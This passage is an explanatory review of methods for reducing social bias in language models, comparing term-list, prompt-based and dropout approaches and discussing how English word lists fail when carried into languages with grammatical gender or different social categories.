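They tested the method on GPT-2 XL, a text generator from 2019, using 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. Without debiasing, an average of 39.4% of continuations showed a given fault, such as a threat or an attack on someone's identity. The average fell to 28.8% with λ = 10 and to 17.6% with λ = 100. Banning a list of 403 words lowered it to 27.2%, about the same as λ = 10, but also blocked harmless uses of those words.

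On CrowS-Pairs, Self-Debias reduced BERT's stereotype score from 60.5% to 56.8%. But it raised BERT's score for sexual orientation from 67.9% to 77.4%, and the other two models tested also got worse in this category. Schick and colleagues suggest that the description fits these pairs badly because some insult gay people in one sentence and straight people in the other, so both sentences are discriminatory.

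The method depends on how well the model can interpret the description. Schick and colleagues tested this by asking models whether a text contained, for example, a threat. The smallest version of GPT-2 did no better than chance, while the largest model tested, with 11 billion parameters, was right 87.3% of the time. A description may therefore help little in a language the model handles poorly. Meade and colleagues note that Self-Debias also can't debias a classifier that uses the model's vectors, because it leaves those vectors unchanged. This limit matters for the hate-speech filters in this field.

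### Dropout needs no description at all

Dropout randomly switches off parts of a neural network at each training step. Developers normally use it to stop a model from memorising its training examples. Webster and colleagues thought it might also weaken stereotypes, because it interrupts how a model learns to associate the words in a sentence. They raised BERT's two dropout rates from 10% each to 15% and 20%, and trained it for another 100,000 steps on ordinary Wikipedia text.

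Dropout worked much better than CDA on first names, reducing the count of gendered completions from 3.4 to 0.7, compared with 3.1 after CDA. It worked less well on the sentence-similarity test, where the correlation fell from 0.56 to 0.43. BERT also became worse at working out whom a pronoun refers to, and its score fell from 0.93 to 0.88. These figures may overstate dropout's benefit, because Webster and colleagues tried several rates and reported those with the least bias. With ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, dropout raised the count for first names from 3.1 to 3.9.

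*From Measurement to Mitigation* used both methods for Maltese, and again only CDA required a gender word list.

### How the methods compare

Meade and colleagues tested the five methods on StereoSet, an English test in which a model chooses between completions of a sentence. For "Our housekeeper is ...", the stereotyped completion is "Mexican" and the contrasting one is "American". The table gives BERT's stereotype scores, where 50% is neutral.

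| Method | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 60.28% | 57.03% | 59.70% |
| CDA | 59.61% | 56.73% | 58.37% |
| Sent-Debias | 59.37% | 57.78% | 58.73% |
| INLP, with labels from a term list | 57.25% | 57.29% | 60.31% |
| Self-Debias | 59.34% | 54.30% | 57.26% |
| Dropout | 60.66% | 57.07% | 59.13% |

None of the methods comes close to removing the bias. Self-Debias was the most reliable, improving the StereoSet score in 11 of 12 cases across four models and three kinds of bias. The three methods that used the term list hardly changed BERT's StereoSet score for race, and two of them made it slightly worse. One reason may be that the racial list is very short and consists partly of the names of continents. But dropout, which uses no list, did no better, and on CrowS-Pairs, CDA improved BERT's score for race as much as Self-Debias did.

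A lower score can also mean that the model has become worse, since choosing at random would give the ideal score of 50%. Sent-Debias reduced GPT-2's gender score from 62.65% to 56.05%, the biggest improvement for gender on this test, but it also more than doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. Meade and colleagues trained their CDA and dropout models for 2,000 steps, far fewer than Webster and colleagues did, so longer training might have given better results.

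The methods need different resources, as the next table shows.

| Method | Term list | Demographic labels | Written prompt | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | Yes, in pairs or larger sets | No | No | Ordinary text and further training |
| Sent-Debias | Yes, in pairs or larger sets | No | No | Varied text containing the listed words |
| INLP | Only if used to make the labels | Yes | No | Enough labelled examples to train classifiers |
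| Self-Debias | No | No | Yes | A model that understands the prompt |
| Dropout | No | No | No | Ordinary text and further training |

The table covers only debiasing. All but one of the bias tests that Webster and colleagues used also rely on lists of gendered words or names.

### The choice of words changes the measured bias

English lists are less well founded than their wide use suggests. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 lists from 18 widely cited papers on measuring bias. Researchers call the words on such lists seeds. In seven of the papers, the researchers took at least some lists from earlier work on bias. Others drew on psychology, government statistics, crowd workers or their own judgement, and often didn't explain their choice.

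Antoniak and Mimno tested how much the choice of list matters by imagining a scholar who wants to know whether book reviews portray women negatively. They trained word vectors on reviews of romances and on reviews of history and biography, then measured how close several published lists of "female" words lay to a set of unpleasant words. One list began with "woman", "women" and "she", and another with "lady", "nun" and "heroine". The lists gave similar results for romances but widely varying results for history and biography, so the scholar's conclusion about which kind of review portrayed women more negatively would depend on the list used.

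Some lists contain the bias they are supposed to measure. A list for "domestic work" includes "mom", which guarantees a link between housework and women. A list for "ugliness" includes "fat" and "wrinkled". Two lists of surnames, one for Black and one for white Americans, both contain "Harris" and "Robinson", and the researchers could hardly separate the two lists' vectors.

The way a list pairs its words also matters. Antoniak and Mimno applied principal component analysis to pairs such as "man/woman" in word vectors trained on *New York Times* articles from the spring of 2016. With the usual pairs, one direction clearly dominated. The words at its female end were "herself", "ms" and "her", while those at its male end were "his" and "himself", but also "baseball", "pitching" and the surname of a baseball player, Syndergaard. When they shuffled the pairs, no single direction dominated, and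 the words at the ends of the strongest one included "outcomes" and "garcia". For social class, however, shuffled pairs produced a stronger direction than the deliberate ones.

*[Re] Badder Seeds* (van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt the experiments without the original code and reproduced most of the results, including the large differences between "female" lists. It only partly reproduced Antoniak and Mimno's finding that two lists are harder to separate when their words have similar meanings. By one of its two measures, this was true in Wikipedia and newspaper text but not in the book reviews. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) cites *Bad Seeds* among several studies showing that measures of bias are brittle.

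Neither *Bad Seeds* nor its replication debiased a model, and both used simple word vectors instead of the sentence vectors of a model like BERT. The results still matter for Sent-Debias, which uses the same statistical procedure to find its bias direction from word pairs. If that direction partly captures baseball, subtracting it also removes some information about baseball from every sentence. Antoniak and Mimno also cite a 2019 study by Sedoc and Ungar, who used vectors from newer models. They found that names and pronouns can produce different bias directions, and that a direction meant to capture gender sometimes captured age. Subtracting such a direction would leave much of the gender bias in place.

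CDA is less exposed to this problem because it doesn't calculate a direction. A poor list makes it miss sentences or produce odd ones, but a wrong pair affects only the sentences that contain its words.

### How far the methods depend on lists

Lin and colleagues claim that single-language methods rely on outside resources such as dictionaries. This is true of CDA and Sent-Debias, but not of INLP when the labels come with the data, as they did for the tweets and biographies. Adversarial training in its usual form doesn't need a dictionary either. It trains a second network to predict the attribute from the model's vectors, which requires labels.

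"Outside resources" could be read more broadly to include labels and written prompts. The remark would then apply to every method described here except dropout, including Lin and colleagues' own label-based method. Labels usually take more work to obtain than word lists. Ravfogel and colleagues trained on more than 255,000 tagged biographies, whereas two words were enough to label 15,000 word vectors as male or female.

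Writing or translating the lists for another language takes little time, since they contain only fifty-seven pairs of gender words and a dozen sets for race and religion. It is harder to determine whether that language has words that serve the same purpose.

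## Why a term list made for one language fails in another

The Finnish pronoun *hän* means both "he" and "she". The pair "he/she" on an English list therefore becomes "hän/hän" in Finnish, and a program that swaps the two words changes nothing. Gamboa and colleagues give the example of "He was timid" and "She was timid", which both translate to *Hän oli arka*.

Steinborn, Dufter and colleagues (2022) had to solve this problem when they translated the gender sentences of CrowS-Pairs into Finnish, German, Indonesian and Thai for *An Information-Theoretic Approach and Dataset for Probing Gender Stereotypes*. "He is a pilot" and "She is a pilot" typically become the same sentence in Indonesian too, and Thai speakers mostly leave such pronouns out. Words like "mother" and "sister" always show gender, but a test limited to them would have missed topics such as work and sport, so the researchers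 used first names instead. The English pair became "Robert is a pilot" and "Olivia is a pilot", and the translators replaced the names with common ones from their own language.

If the two sentences in a pair are identical, a bias test has nothing to compare. This matters less for debiasing. A Finnish sentence that contains *hän* and no other clue to gender doesn't link timidity to men or to women, so CDA has nothing to correct. But names and nouns then carry most of the information about gender, so the list has to include them, and a name can have different associations in different languages. *French CrowS-Pairs* (Névéol, Dupont and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which "Amy", an ordinary name in American English, suggested the upper class in Spanish.

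### Agreement turns one change into several

In French, "Women talk a lot" can be *Les femmes sont bavardes*. The same sentence about men is *Les hommes sont bavards*, because the adjective has to agree with the noun. A program that swaps only the listed word produces *Les hommes sont bavardes*, which is ungrammatical.

When Névéol and colleagues translated CrowS-Pairs, they reworded this sentence with *parlent à tort et à travers*, roughly "talk all over the place", which has the same form for men and women. Translators can do this for the 1,467 pairs in that test, but not for the hundreds of thousands of sentences that CDA may change.

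German sentences can change even more. "He is the doctor here" is *Er ist der Arzt hier*, and the version with "she" is *Sie ist die Ärztin hier*. Only *ist* and *hier* stay the same. *From Measurement to Mitigation* reports grammatical errors in 25.5% of the swapped sentences it sampled in Maltese, which also has grammatical gender.

### Masculine nouns for everyone

Unlike Finnish nouns, Icelandic nouns have a grammatical gender, but it often doesn't indicate the person's gender. Gamboa and colleagues give the example of *hjúkrunarfræðingur*, a masculine noun for nurses of any gender, although a feminine word, *hjúkrunarkona*, also exists. Most occupations have no such alternative. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a review of Icelandic tests for language models, cites a study of 394 occupation terms, of which 381 were masculine, eight feminine and five neuter.

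The same review gives an example of researchers wrongly assuming that every occupation has a masculine and a feminine form. GAMBIT+, a 2025 test of gender bias in tools that score translations, required pairs of translations that differed only in the gender of an occupation. Italian has *il professore* and *la professoressa*, but Icelandic has no feminine word for "professor", so the Icelandic pair used the titles *Herra* and *Frú* ("Mr" and "Mrs"), which are very rare in modern Icelandic. Other pairs contained invented feminine nouns, such as *rithöfundarkonunnar* for a female writer. The two versions of "nuclear power plant operator" used the same invented noun, with "(fem.)" added after it in one.

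Whether such nouns belong on a list of male words is hard to decide. If the list includes them, a program that uses it to label sentences for INLP will label a sentence about a female professor as male. Leaving them out treats them as neutral, but evidence from other languages suggests that readers don't interpret them that way. *Man Made Language Models?* (2025) describes an experiment in which people read about a group and then judged a continuation that mentioned, for example, women. English readers followed stereotypes about the occupation, while French and German readers tended to imagine men whenever the noun was a masculine plural, even for occupations associated with women.

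### Words with more than one meaning

The Spanish word *alemán* can mean a German man or the German language. The program in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues, 2019) could not distinguish the two meanings, so it could turn a sentence about the language into one about a German woman. The French word *femme* can mean "woman" or "wife". Its male counterpart is *homme* ("man") in the first sense and *mari* ("husband") in the second, so a list with only one pair will produce mistakes.

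English lists have the same weakness, as in the example of "black" and "white" walls, but the ambiguous words differ between languages, so a translator can't find them by checking the English list. Chávez Mulsa and Spanakis removed ambiguous words from their Dutch lists and looked for substitutes, while other researchers kept them and warned readers about the effect on the results.

Some English words have no exact equivalent in other languages. Ramesh and colleagues note that this is often true of family terms, particularly in Southeast Asian languages. Even "uncle/aunt" may have only an approximate translation.

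### How grammatical gender distorts the bias subspace

Grammatical gender can cause wider problems in Sent-Debias than in CDA, because it can distort the direction that Sent-Debias subtracts from every vector. If two paired French sentences differ in both the noun and the adjective ending, the difference between their vectors reflects both changes. The direction may then encode grammatical agreement as well as ideas about men and women, and subtracting it could remove grammatical information that the model needs.

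In the word vectors studied in *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020), grammatical gender had a stronger effect than stereotyped links between gender and particular topics. Reducing every word in the training text to its dictionary form may weaken both effects, but it also removes grammatical endings.

Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, tried to remove bias from Spanish and French word vectors while keeping the grammar. They looked for two directions, one for what they call semantic gender and one for grammatical gender. To find the first, they applied principal component analysis to pairs such as *mujer* ("woman") and *hombre* ("man"), as researchers do in English. They needed another technique for grammatical gender, because a noun like *agua* ("water") has no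 masculine partner. They collected about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns and used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates two labelled groups. It predicted a noun's grammatical gender with 92% accuracy in Spanish and 83% in French.

The two directions overlapped. Their cosine similarity was 0.389, where 0 means that two directions are at right angles and 1 that they are the same. Some overlap is natural, since *mujer* is feminine in both senses. Zhou and colleagues then subtracted the grammatical part from the first direction:

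$$d_s = d_{PCA} - \langle d_{PCA}, d_g \rangle d_g$$

Here *d<sub>PCA</sub>* is the direction from the word pairs, *d<sub>g</sub>* is the grammatical direction and *d<sub>s</sub>* is the corrected semantic direction. The subtraction is the same as in Sent-Debias, but it corrects the bias direction itself before any word is changed. Along *d<sub>s</sub>*, most nouns for objects, such as "map" and "spoon", lay close to the neutral point.

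Words for people needed a new definition of bias. The vector of *enfermera* ("female nurse") should lie on the female side and that of *enfermero* ("male nurse") on the male side, because that is what the words mean. Zhou and colleagues therefore asked whether the two forms lean equally far:

$$b_w = \big|\,|s(w_m)| - |s(w_f)|\,\big|$$

In this formula, *s* measures how much closer a word lies to a set of male words than to a set of female ones, and *w<sub>m</sub>* and *w<sub>f</sub>* are the masculine and feminine forms. For example, if *enfermero* scored 0.10 and *enfermera* −0.25, the bias would be 0.15. In the Spanish vectors, feminine occupation words generally leaned further toward the female side than masculine ones did toward the male side.

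To reduce the bias, the researchers removed the *d<sub>s</sub>* part from nouns for objects. They moved each pair of occupation words along *d<sub>s</sub>* until both forms were equally far from the neutral point. In their most successful version, they also debiased a set of English vectors beforehand and aligned the Spanish or French vectors with them. The difference between masculine and feminine occupation words across the whole set fell from 3.69 to 0.31 in Spanish and from 2.34 to 0.24 in French. These drops are weak evidence of reduced bias, because the measure tests for the same symmetry that the method is designed to produce.

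A translation task was a more independent test. Given "good", "doctor" and the feminine adjective *buena*, a program had to find *doctora*. A score of 1 would mean that the program always ranked the right word first. Before debiasing, the Spanish score was 0.69 for masculine words and 0.21 for feminine ones. Debiasing changed these to 0.64 and 0.35, narrowing the gap from 0.49 to 0.29. More than a quarter of that narrowing came from the lower score on masculine words.

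The method requires three lists instead of one: gendered word pairs, thousands of nouns labelled by grammatical gender, and occupation words in both masculine and feminine forms. Zhou and colleagues left out words with only one form, such as the French *médecin* ("doctor"), so the method as tested doesn't cover most Icelandic occupation words, which also have only one form.

They also used vectors that stay the same wherever a word appears, unlike those of BERT. Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, looked for the grammatical direction in four newer models, including mBERT and XLM-R. This is difficult partly because nouns for objects can pick up social associations from ordinary text. In Spanish, for example, writers often connect the feminine *luna* ("moon") with softness and the masculine *sol* ("sun")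 with strength. Xiao and Li put almost 6,000 nouns per language into short, neutral sentences, which gave a cleaner grammatical direction than sentences from Wikipedia. Taking the difference between the average masculine and average feminine vectors worked better than linear discriminant analysis.

A language model generated the candidate nouns and people filtered them, so making such lists probably takes less work than it did in 2019. Xiao and Li tested whether they could remove grammatical gender from nouns for objects while keeping the difference between male and female occupation words. This is a step towards debiasing, but it doesn't show that a model treats men and women more equally.

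### Repairing the sentence after a swap

Zmigrod and colleagues developed a version of CDA that also corrects the words around the swapped noun. Their example is *El ingeniero alemán es muy experto* ("The German engineer is very skilled"). For a female engineer it becomes *La ingeniera alemana es muy experta*, so four of the six words change. The program works in four steps:

1. It analyses the sentence, finding each word's dictionary form, its part of speech, its grammatical tags (such as "masculine, singular") and its links to other words.
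2. It changes the gender tag of one noun for a person, here *ingeniero*.
3. It works out which other tags have to change.
4. It produces the new word forms, for example *experta* from the dictionary form *experto* and the tags "feminine, singular".

The third step is the new part. It uses a Markov random field, a statistical model that scores combinations of tags:

$$P(m \mid T, p) \propto \prod_{(i,j,\ell) \in T} \phi_i(m_i)\, \psi(m_i, m_j \mid p_i, p_j, \ell)$$

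*T* is the set of grammatical links in the sentence. Each link, of type *ℓ*, connects two words *i* and *j* with tags *m<sub>i</sub>* and *m<sub>j</sub>* and parts of speech *p<sub>i</sub>* and *p<sub>j</sub>*. The factor *ψ* is high if the tags agree in the way the language requires, and the model learns this agreement from analysed sentences. The factor *φ* discourages unnecessary changes by equalling *α* if a word keeps its original tag and 1 if it doesn't.

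Zmigrod and colleagues set *α* to about 2.7. Suppose *ψ* is 10 for a feminine adjective linked to a feminine noun and 0.5 for a masculine adjective linked to the same noun. Keeping *experto* masculine scores 2.7 × 0.5 = 1.35, while making it feminine scores 1 × 10 = 10, so the program changes it. The Spanish word *es* ("is") has no gender, so it stays the same. Hebrew verbs show gender, so a Hebrew model has to learn different rules.

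To check the program's output, native speakers rewrote 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences by hand. The program produced the right word form about 90% of the time in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew, but it found only about 74% of the tags that needed changing in Spanish and 62% in Hebrew. It did especially poorly on phrases like *un ingeniero y escritor* ("an engineer and writer"), because it couldn't identify both nouns as referring to the same person.

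Zmigrod and colleagues then applied the method to Wikipedia text in Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian, and trained a language model on the result. They measured stereotyping by comparing the probabilities of phrases such as "the good engineer" in the masculine and the feminine. Their method reduced the difference by a factor of 2.5 on average, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. One-word swaps reduced the difference in only some of the languages.

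The next table gives the log probability of three Spanish phrases under models trained on different versions of the text. Numbers closer to zero mean a phrase is more likely.

| Phrase | Original text | With one-word swaps | With repaired sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| *El ingeniero bueno* (male, correct) | −27.63 | −27.80 | −28.50 |
| *La ingeniera buena* (female, correct) | −31.34 | −31.65 | −30.46 |
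| *El ingeniera bueno* (ungrammatical) | −32.22 | −27.06 | −33.49 |

With one-word swaps, the ungrammatical phrase became more likely than either correct one, and the gap between the male and female phrases grew slightly, from 3.71 to 3.85. With repaired sentences, the gap fell to 1.96 and the ungrammatical phrase became less likely than before. Repaired sentences had a similar advantage in grammar over one-word swaps in the other languages, except Hebrew, where the program had made more mistakes.

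The method still needs a term list, which Zmigrod and colleagues made by extracting nouns for people from WordNet, a dictionary database, and filtering them by hand. This gave 259 pairs in Spanish but only 95 in Hebrew. Each language also needs a treebank (sentences with their grammatical analysis), a parser to analyse new sentences, a program that finds dictionary forms, and another that produces inflected ones. The treebanks ranged from 5,241 training sentences in Hebrew to 14,554 in French. Languages with little digital text are the least likely to have all of these resources. All four test languages have just two genders, whereas Ramesh and colleagues mention languages with up to 20.

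Current language models could probably rewrite many Spanish sentences without these separate tools. In smaller languages, native speakers would still have to check the results, as the invented Icelandic nouns show. Correct agreement also doesn't help when no feminine noun exists.

### Groups that the original list leaves out

Caste, a hereditary social rank, is a major source of discrimination in India, but Gamboa and colleagues report that English bias datasets never include it. The lists Meade and colleagues used also omit it, and their religious terms refer only to Judaism, Christianity and Islam. Even a flawless Hindi translation of these lists would therefore contain no terms for caste or for Hinduism, the religion of most Indians. CDA would leave sentences about caste unchanged, and Sent-Debias would have no examples from which to find a caste direction.

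Term lists miss different categories in other countries. Researchers working on Chinese added household registration, which ties access to many public services to the place where a person is registered. Those working on Korean added family structure, marital status and pregnancy.

American categories can also fit other countries badly. Researchers in Sweden and South Korea considered race, as American tests treat it, less relevant to their countries and merged it with ethnicity and nationality. Névéol and colleagues found that CrowS-Pairs contrasts "black" with "Irish" or "Spanish" under the heading of race. In French, "black" refers to ethnicity and the other two words to nationality, so a swap would change two characteristics at once. Névéol's team marked 24 sentences as specific to American culture and another 17 as untranslatable.

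They also asked French speakers to contribute stereotypes. Nationality accounted for 30% of the roughly 210 sentences they kept, and ethnicity or skin colour for 3%. The nationality category included prejudices about parts of France, such as a claim that people from Lorraine have a ridiculous accent. A translated American list would not include Lorraine. The percentages may not represent France as a whole, because only 26 volunteers contributed and the researchers recruited them through social media and mailing lists in the French research community.

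Locally written sentences don't always reveal more bias than translated ones. mBERT's stereotype score was 57.1% on the new French sentences and 50.2% on the translated ones, but the three French models scored lower on the new sentences. Term lists still need local groups because a method can't reduce bias against people missing from its list. Marinova and colleagues (2023) used their own knowledge of Bulgaria's ethnic minorities to write new test sentences in Bulgarian. Anyone making a Bulgarian term list would need the same knowledge.

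## Translating term lists into each language

Despite these problems, three teams have extended English term lists to other languages. One worked on six Indian languages, one on Maltese, and one on German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese.

Translating a term list costs little. For *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025), researchers paid professional translators £0.20 a word to write masculine and feminine versions of sentences in French, Spanish, Ukrainian and Russian. At that rate, a list of 193 word pairs would cost about £77 per language. Translating a bias test would cost far more, about £3,600 per language for one sentence from each of the 1,508 pairs in CrowS-Pairs, if the sentences average a dozen words.

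An accurate translation also copies any faults in the English list. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, found lists that count "nurse" as a female word or include animals such as "cow/bull". Translation can also add faults. The English list in *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space* (2025) uses "caucasian" for white people, but the literal Russian equivalent means people from the Caucasus, who face discrimination in Russia. Görge's team had a language model draft new lists, which people then checked. This method might also provide a starting point in other languages.

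### Swapping in English, then translating the sentences

Vashishtha, Ahuja and Sitaram (2023), in *On Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Biases in Multilingual Settings*, carried out CDA in English and machine-translated the resulting sentences into Hindi, Punjabi, Bengali, Tamil, Gujarati and Marathi, instead of translating the term list. They chose this method because hiring people to collect word pairs is expensive for low-resource languages, and one-word swaps break the grammar of a language like Hindi, whose verbs show gender.

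Their list combined 193 English pairs from earlier work with pairs of Indian first names that a program matched by similar spelling. They applied it to 20,000 sentences from English Wikipedia that mentioned Indian food, places, languages or religions. They therefore used one list for all six languages, and the only new resource each language needed for debiasing was a translation program.

To test the result, they adapted the sentence-completion test that Webster and colleagues had used for BERT. Native speakers corrected machine translations of its 14 templates, and the researchers filled them with pairs of names, from 19 pairs in Tamil to 164 in Hindi. Scores run from 0, when none of a model's completions depend on the gender of the name, to 1, when all of them do. The table gives averages for the six Indian languages. IndicBERT is a small model trained on Indian languages.

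| Method | XLM-R | IndicBERT | mBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| CDA in English only | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| CDA in the tested language only | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| CDA in English and the tested language | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| CDA in all six Indian languages | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Self-Debias, English prompt | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Self-Debias, translated prompt | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

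The translated sentences reduced bias in XLM-R and IndicBERT, especially when the researchers used all six languages together, but most of the bias remained. They made little difference to mBERT on average, though its score for Marathi rose from 0.71 to 0.88 after training on the six languages.

Some of the improvement may come from the extra training on text about India rather than from the swaps, because Vashishtha and colleagues compared their models with untreated ones. A fairer comparison would train a second copy of each model on the same sentences without the swaps. Görge and colleagues describe the lack of such a comparison as a common flaw in debiasing research. The test also favours this version of CDA because both use Indian names.

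### A Maltese list corrected by a linguist

*From Measurement to Mitigation* machine-translated an English gender list into Maltese, and a linguist who is a native Maltese speaker corrected the result. Some pairs had to be removed. For example, "gal" and "chick" were both translated as *tfajla*, and "brideprice" had no Maltese equivalent. The final list had 193 pairs.

A program then used the list to swap words in a collection of 411,000 Maltese sentences, changing 17.4% of them. About a quarter of the changed sentences that the researchers sampled had grammatical errors. If that rate holds throughout, about 18,000 sentences contained errors, too many to correct by hand. Checking the changed sentences was a much bigger job than checking the list, which one linguist could do.

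The team tested two models: BERTu, trained only on Maltese, and mBERTu, which is mBERT trained further on Maltese. For the main test, they used a Maltese version of CrowS-Pairs that native speakers had translated and adapted. CDA moved BERTu's stereotype score from 55.40% to 49.19%, much closer to the neutral 50%, and mBERTu's from 51.20% to 48.83%. The researchers count the change in mBERTu as a reduction in bias, but its score was almost as far from 50% after CDA as before.

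They also trained both models with dropout on the same sentences without the swaps, which gives a rough idea of what extra training can do without a list. BERTu improved only to 53.92%, so the list seems to have helped BERTu. But mBERTu reached 50.16%, better than with CDA. In a second test, which measures gender associations in sentence vectors, CDA again did better for BERTu and dropout for mBERTu.

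BERTu still showed signs of bias after CDA, despite its near-perfect score. Before CDA, its vector for *tabiba* ("female doctor") lay closer to the word for "incompetent", while *tabib* ("male doctor") lay closer to "competent". After CDA, words for professional qualities still lay closer to the male form. This evidence comes from two-dimensional plots, which can distort distances, so it is weaker than the scores.

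The study also offers some evidence on whether correcting translations by hand is worthwhile. The researchers tried GuiDebias, a method that fine-tunes BERT models on prepared text, with two sets of Maltese data. One was a machine translation that left some words in English. The other contained sentences that ChatGPT generated from the corrected word list and the researchers then checked. The checked data gave BERTu a better CrowS-Pairs score (55.46% against 57.84%) but gave mBERTu a worse one (53.31% against 51.58%), and neither set improved on the untreated models. On the test of sentence vectors, the checked data worked better for mBERTu. The comparison is inconclusive, partly because the two sets differed in more than the checking.

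### How Multiple-Debias works

*Multiple-Debias*, published in April 2026, relies much more on machine translation. It covers gender, race and religion in mBERT and XLM-R, and combines two existing methods in four steps:

1. The researchers translated an English term list into Chinese, German, Spanish and Japanese with DeepL, a machine translation service. They checked the Chinese and German lists by hand, but not the Spanish and Japanese ones.
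2. They took Wikipedia text in these languages and English, on average 26.8 million tokens (words or parts of words) per language, and swapped the listed terms. In Chinese, for example, 他 ("he") became 她 ("she"), and in German *afrikanisch* ("African") became *europäisch* ("European").
3. They trained each model on all five languages together. One version changed all the model's parameters, which is called full fine-tuning. Three cheaper versions left the original parameters alone and trained small additions: extra layers (adapter tuning), extra vectors in every layer (prefix tuning) or extra vectors in the input only (prompt tuning).
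4. When using the trained model, they applied Self-Debias with its written prompts translated into each language.

Using each language's own Wikipedia keeps local subject matter that Vashishtha and colleagues could only approximate with English sentences about India. But it brings back the grammar problem, because the researchers describe no step for correcting the rest of a sentence after swapping a term.

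Their own examples show how easily translation can change a term's meaning. They translate "Jewish/Christian" into Japanese as ユダヤ教/キリスト教, which means "Judaism/Christianity". A program looking for ユダヤ教 would miss ユダヤ人, the ordinary word for a Jewish person. The German prompt about race uses *Farbe* ("colour" in general), where a German speaker would normally write *Hautfarbe* ("skin colour").

Two of the *Multiple-Debias* researchers, Aimin Yang and Dong Zhou, also worked on the 2023 paper by Lin and colleagues, which presented independence from "sensitive attribute dictionaries" as an advantage. The two projects don't necessarily conflict. The 2023 method needs demographic labels, which Wikipedia sentences don't have, so a term list was an obvious alternative. But *Multiple-Debias* doesn't cite the earlier paper or explain why the objection to term lists no longer applies.

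### Most of the gain for gender came from the prompts

To measure bias, the researchers translated CrowS-Pairs with DeepL. They report how far each stereotype score lies from 50%, so 0 is ideal. The table gives the results for gender in mBERT. They compared their method with an existing one, single-language CDA, but don't specify whether they trained it in English or in the tested language.

| Method | German | Chinese | Spanish | Japanese | Average |
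|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 8.48 | 2.50 | 4.26 | 3.58 | 4.71 |
| Single-language CDA | 12.73 | 0.83 | 22.81 | 3.49 | 9.97 |
| Multilingual CDA | 10.61 | 2.71 | 3.78 | 2.31 | 4.85 |
| Translated prompts only | 0.83 | 3.33 | 2.98 | 3.43 | 2.64 |
| Full method, prompt tuning | 3.38 | 2.50 | 2.41 | 0.69 | 2.24 |

Multilingual CDA, the part that needs the term lists, made the average slightly worse. The translated prompts, which need no list, lowered it from 4.71 to 2.64 by themselves, which is 84% of the improvement achieved by the best of four combined versions. The four versions averaged 2.95, slightly worse than the prompts alone.

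Single-language CDA did the most damage in Spanish and German, the two languages with grammatical gender, as one would expect if ungrammatical swaps caused it. But grammar can't be the whole explanation, because the same method reduced XLM-R's score from 8.60 to 0.26 in Spanish and from 7.35 to 1.37 in German. The scores also don't show the direction of the bias, so a distance of 22.81 could mean that mBERT preferred the stereotyped sentence in about 73% of the Spanish pairs or in about 27%. *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (Reusens, Borchert and colleagues, 2023) found that debiasing sometimes pushed mBERT past the neutral point, so that it began to favour the less stereotyped sentences.

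The lists had a larger effect on XLM-R, whose average was 6.96 before debiasing. Multilingual CDA lowered it to 4.73, the translated prompts to 4.59, and the best combination, with adapter tuning, to 2.02. Single-language CDA lowered it to 3.20, more than either part of the new method did alone.

The prompts may not work as well in other languages. In the study of Indian languages, Self-Debias raised the average bias of all three models, whether the prompt was in English or translated. The two teams studied different languages and used different tests, and the choice of test seems to matter. Both used one test, MBE, which takes sentences from existing translations and checks whether a model assigns higher probability to those with male words than to those with female words. On this test, both teams found Self-Debias unreliable for XLM-R.

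### Many of the differences could be chance

The researchers don't state how many sentence pairs their test contains, but nearly all the Chinese scores for gender and race are multiples of 1/120, which suggests 120 pairs. Reusens and colleagues had used three samples of 40 pairs for their translated test, which would also total 120.

With so few pairs, even a model without any bias would rarely score exactly 50%. For a model that chooses at random, the expected distance from 50% is roughly:

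$$E\,|s - 50| \approx 50\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}$$

Here *s* is the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the stereotyped sentence, and *n* is the number of pairs. With *n* = 120, the result is about 3.6 points. The untreated mBERT's average of 4.71 is not much higher, so there was little gender bias for this test to detect. The 2.64 and 2.24 are both lower than expected from random choices.

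Comparisons between methods are somewhat more reliable because every method is tested on the same pairs, but the difference between 2.64 and 2.24 is a net change of only about two pairs in 480. The researchers also trained each model with only one random seed, so another run could rank the methods differently. Chance probably doesn't explain the 22.81 in Spanish, though. Single-language CDA does seem to have harmed that model or overcorrected it.

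### Race and religion

The results for race and religion vary even more. The next table gives averages for the four languages. For the full method, it gives the mean of the four versions instead of the best one.

| Method | Race, mBERT | Race, XLM-R | Religion, mBERT | Religion, XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 7.02 | 7.84 | 16.08 | 15.64 |
| Single-language CDA | 9.04 | 10.76 | 19.26 | 10.42 |
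| Single-language Self-Debias | 7.44 | 5.33 | 7.05 | 12.74 |
| Multilingual CDA | 7.16 | 12.31 | 15.05 | 11.50 |
| Translated prompts only | 6.39 | 8.02 | 10.80 | 13.34 |
| Full method, mean of four versions | 5.97 | 8.98 | 15.71 | 7.15 |

The full method worked best on religion in XLM-R, where the version with full fine-tuning reduced the average from 15.64 to 5.19. This is the study's best evidence that the lists and prompts can work better together than separately.

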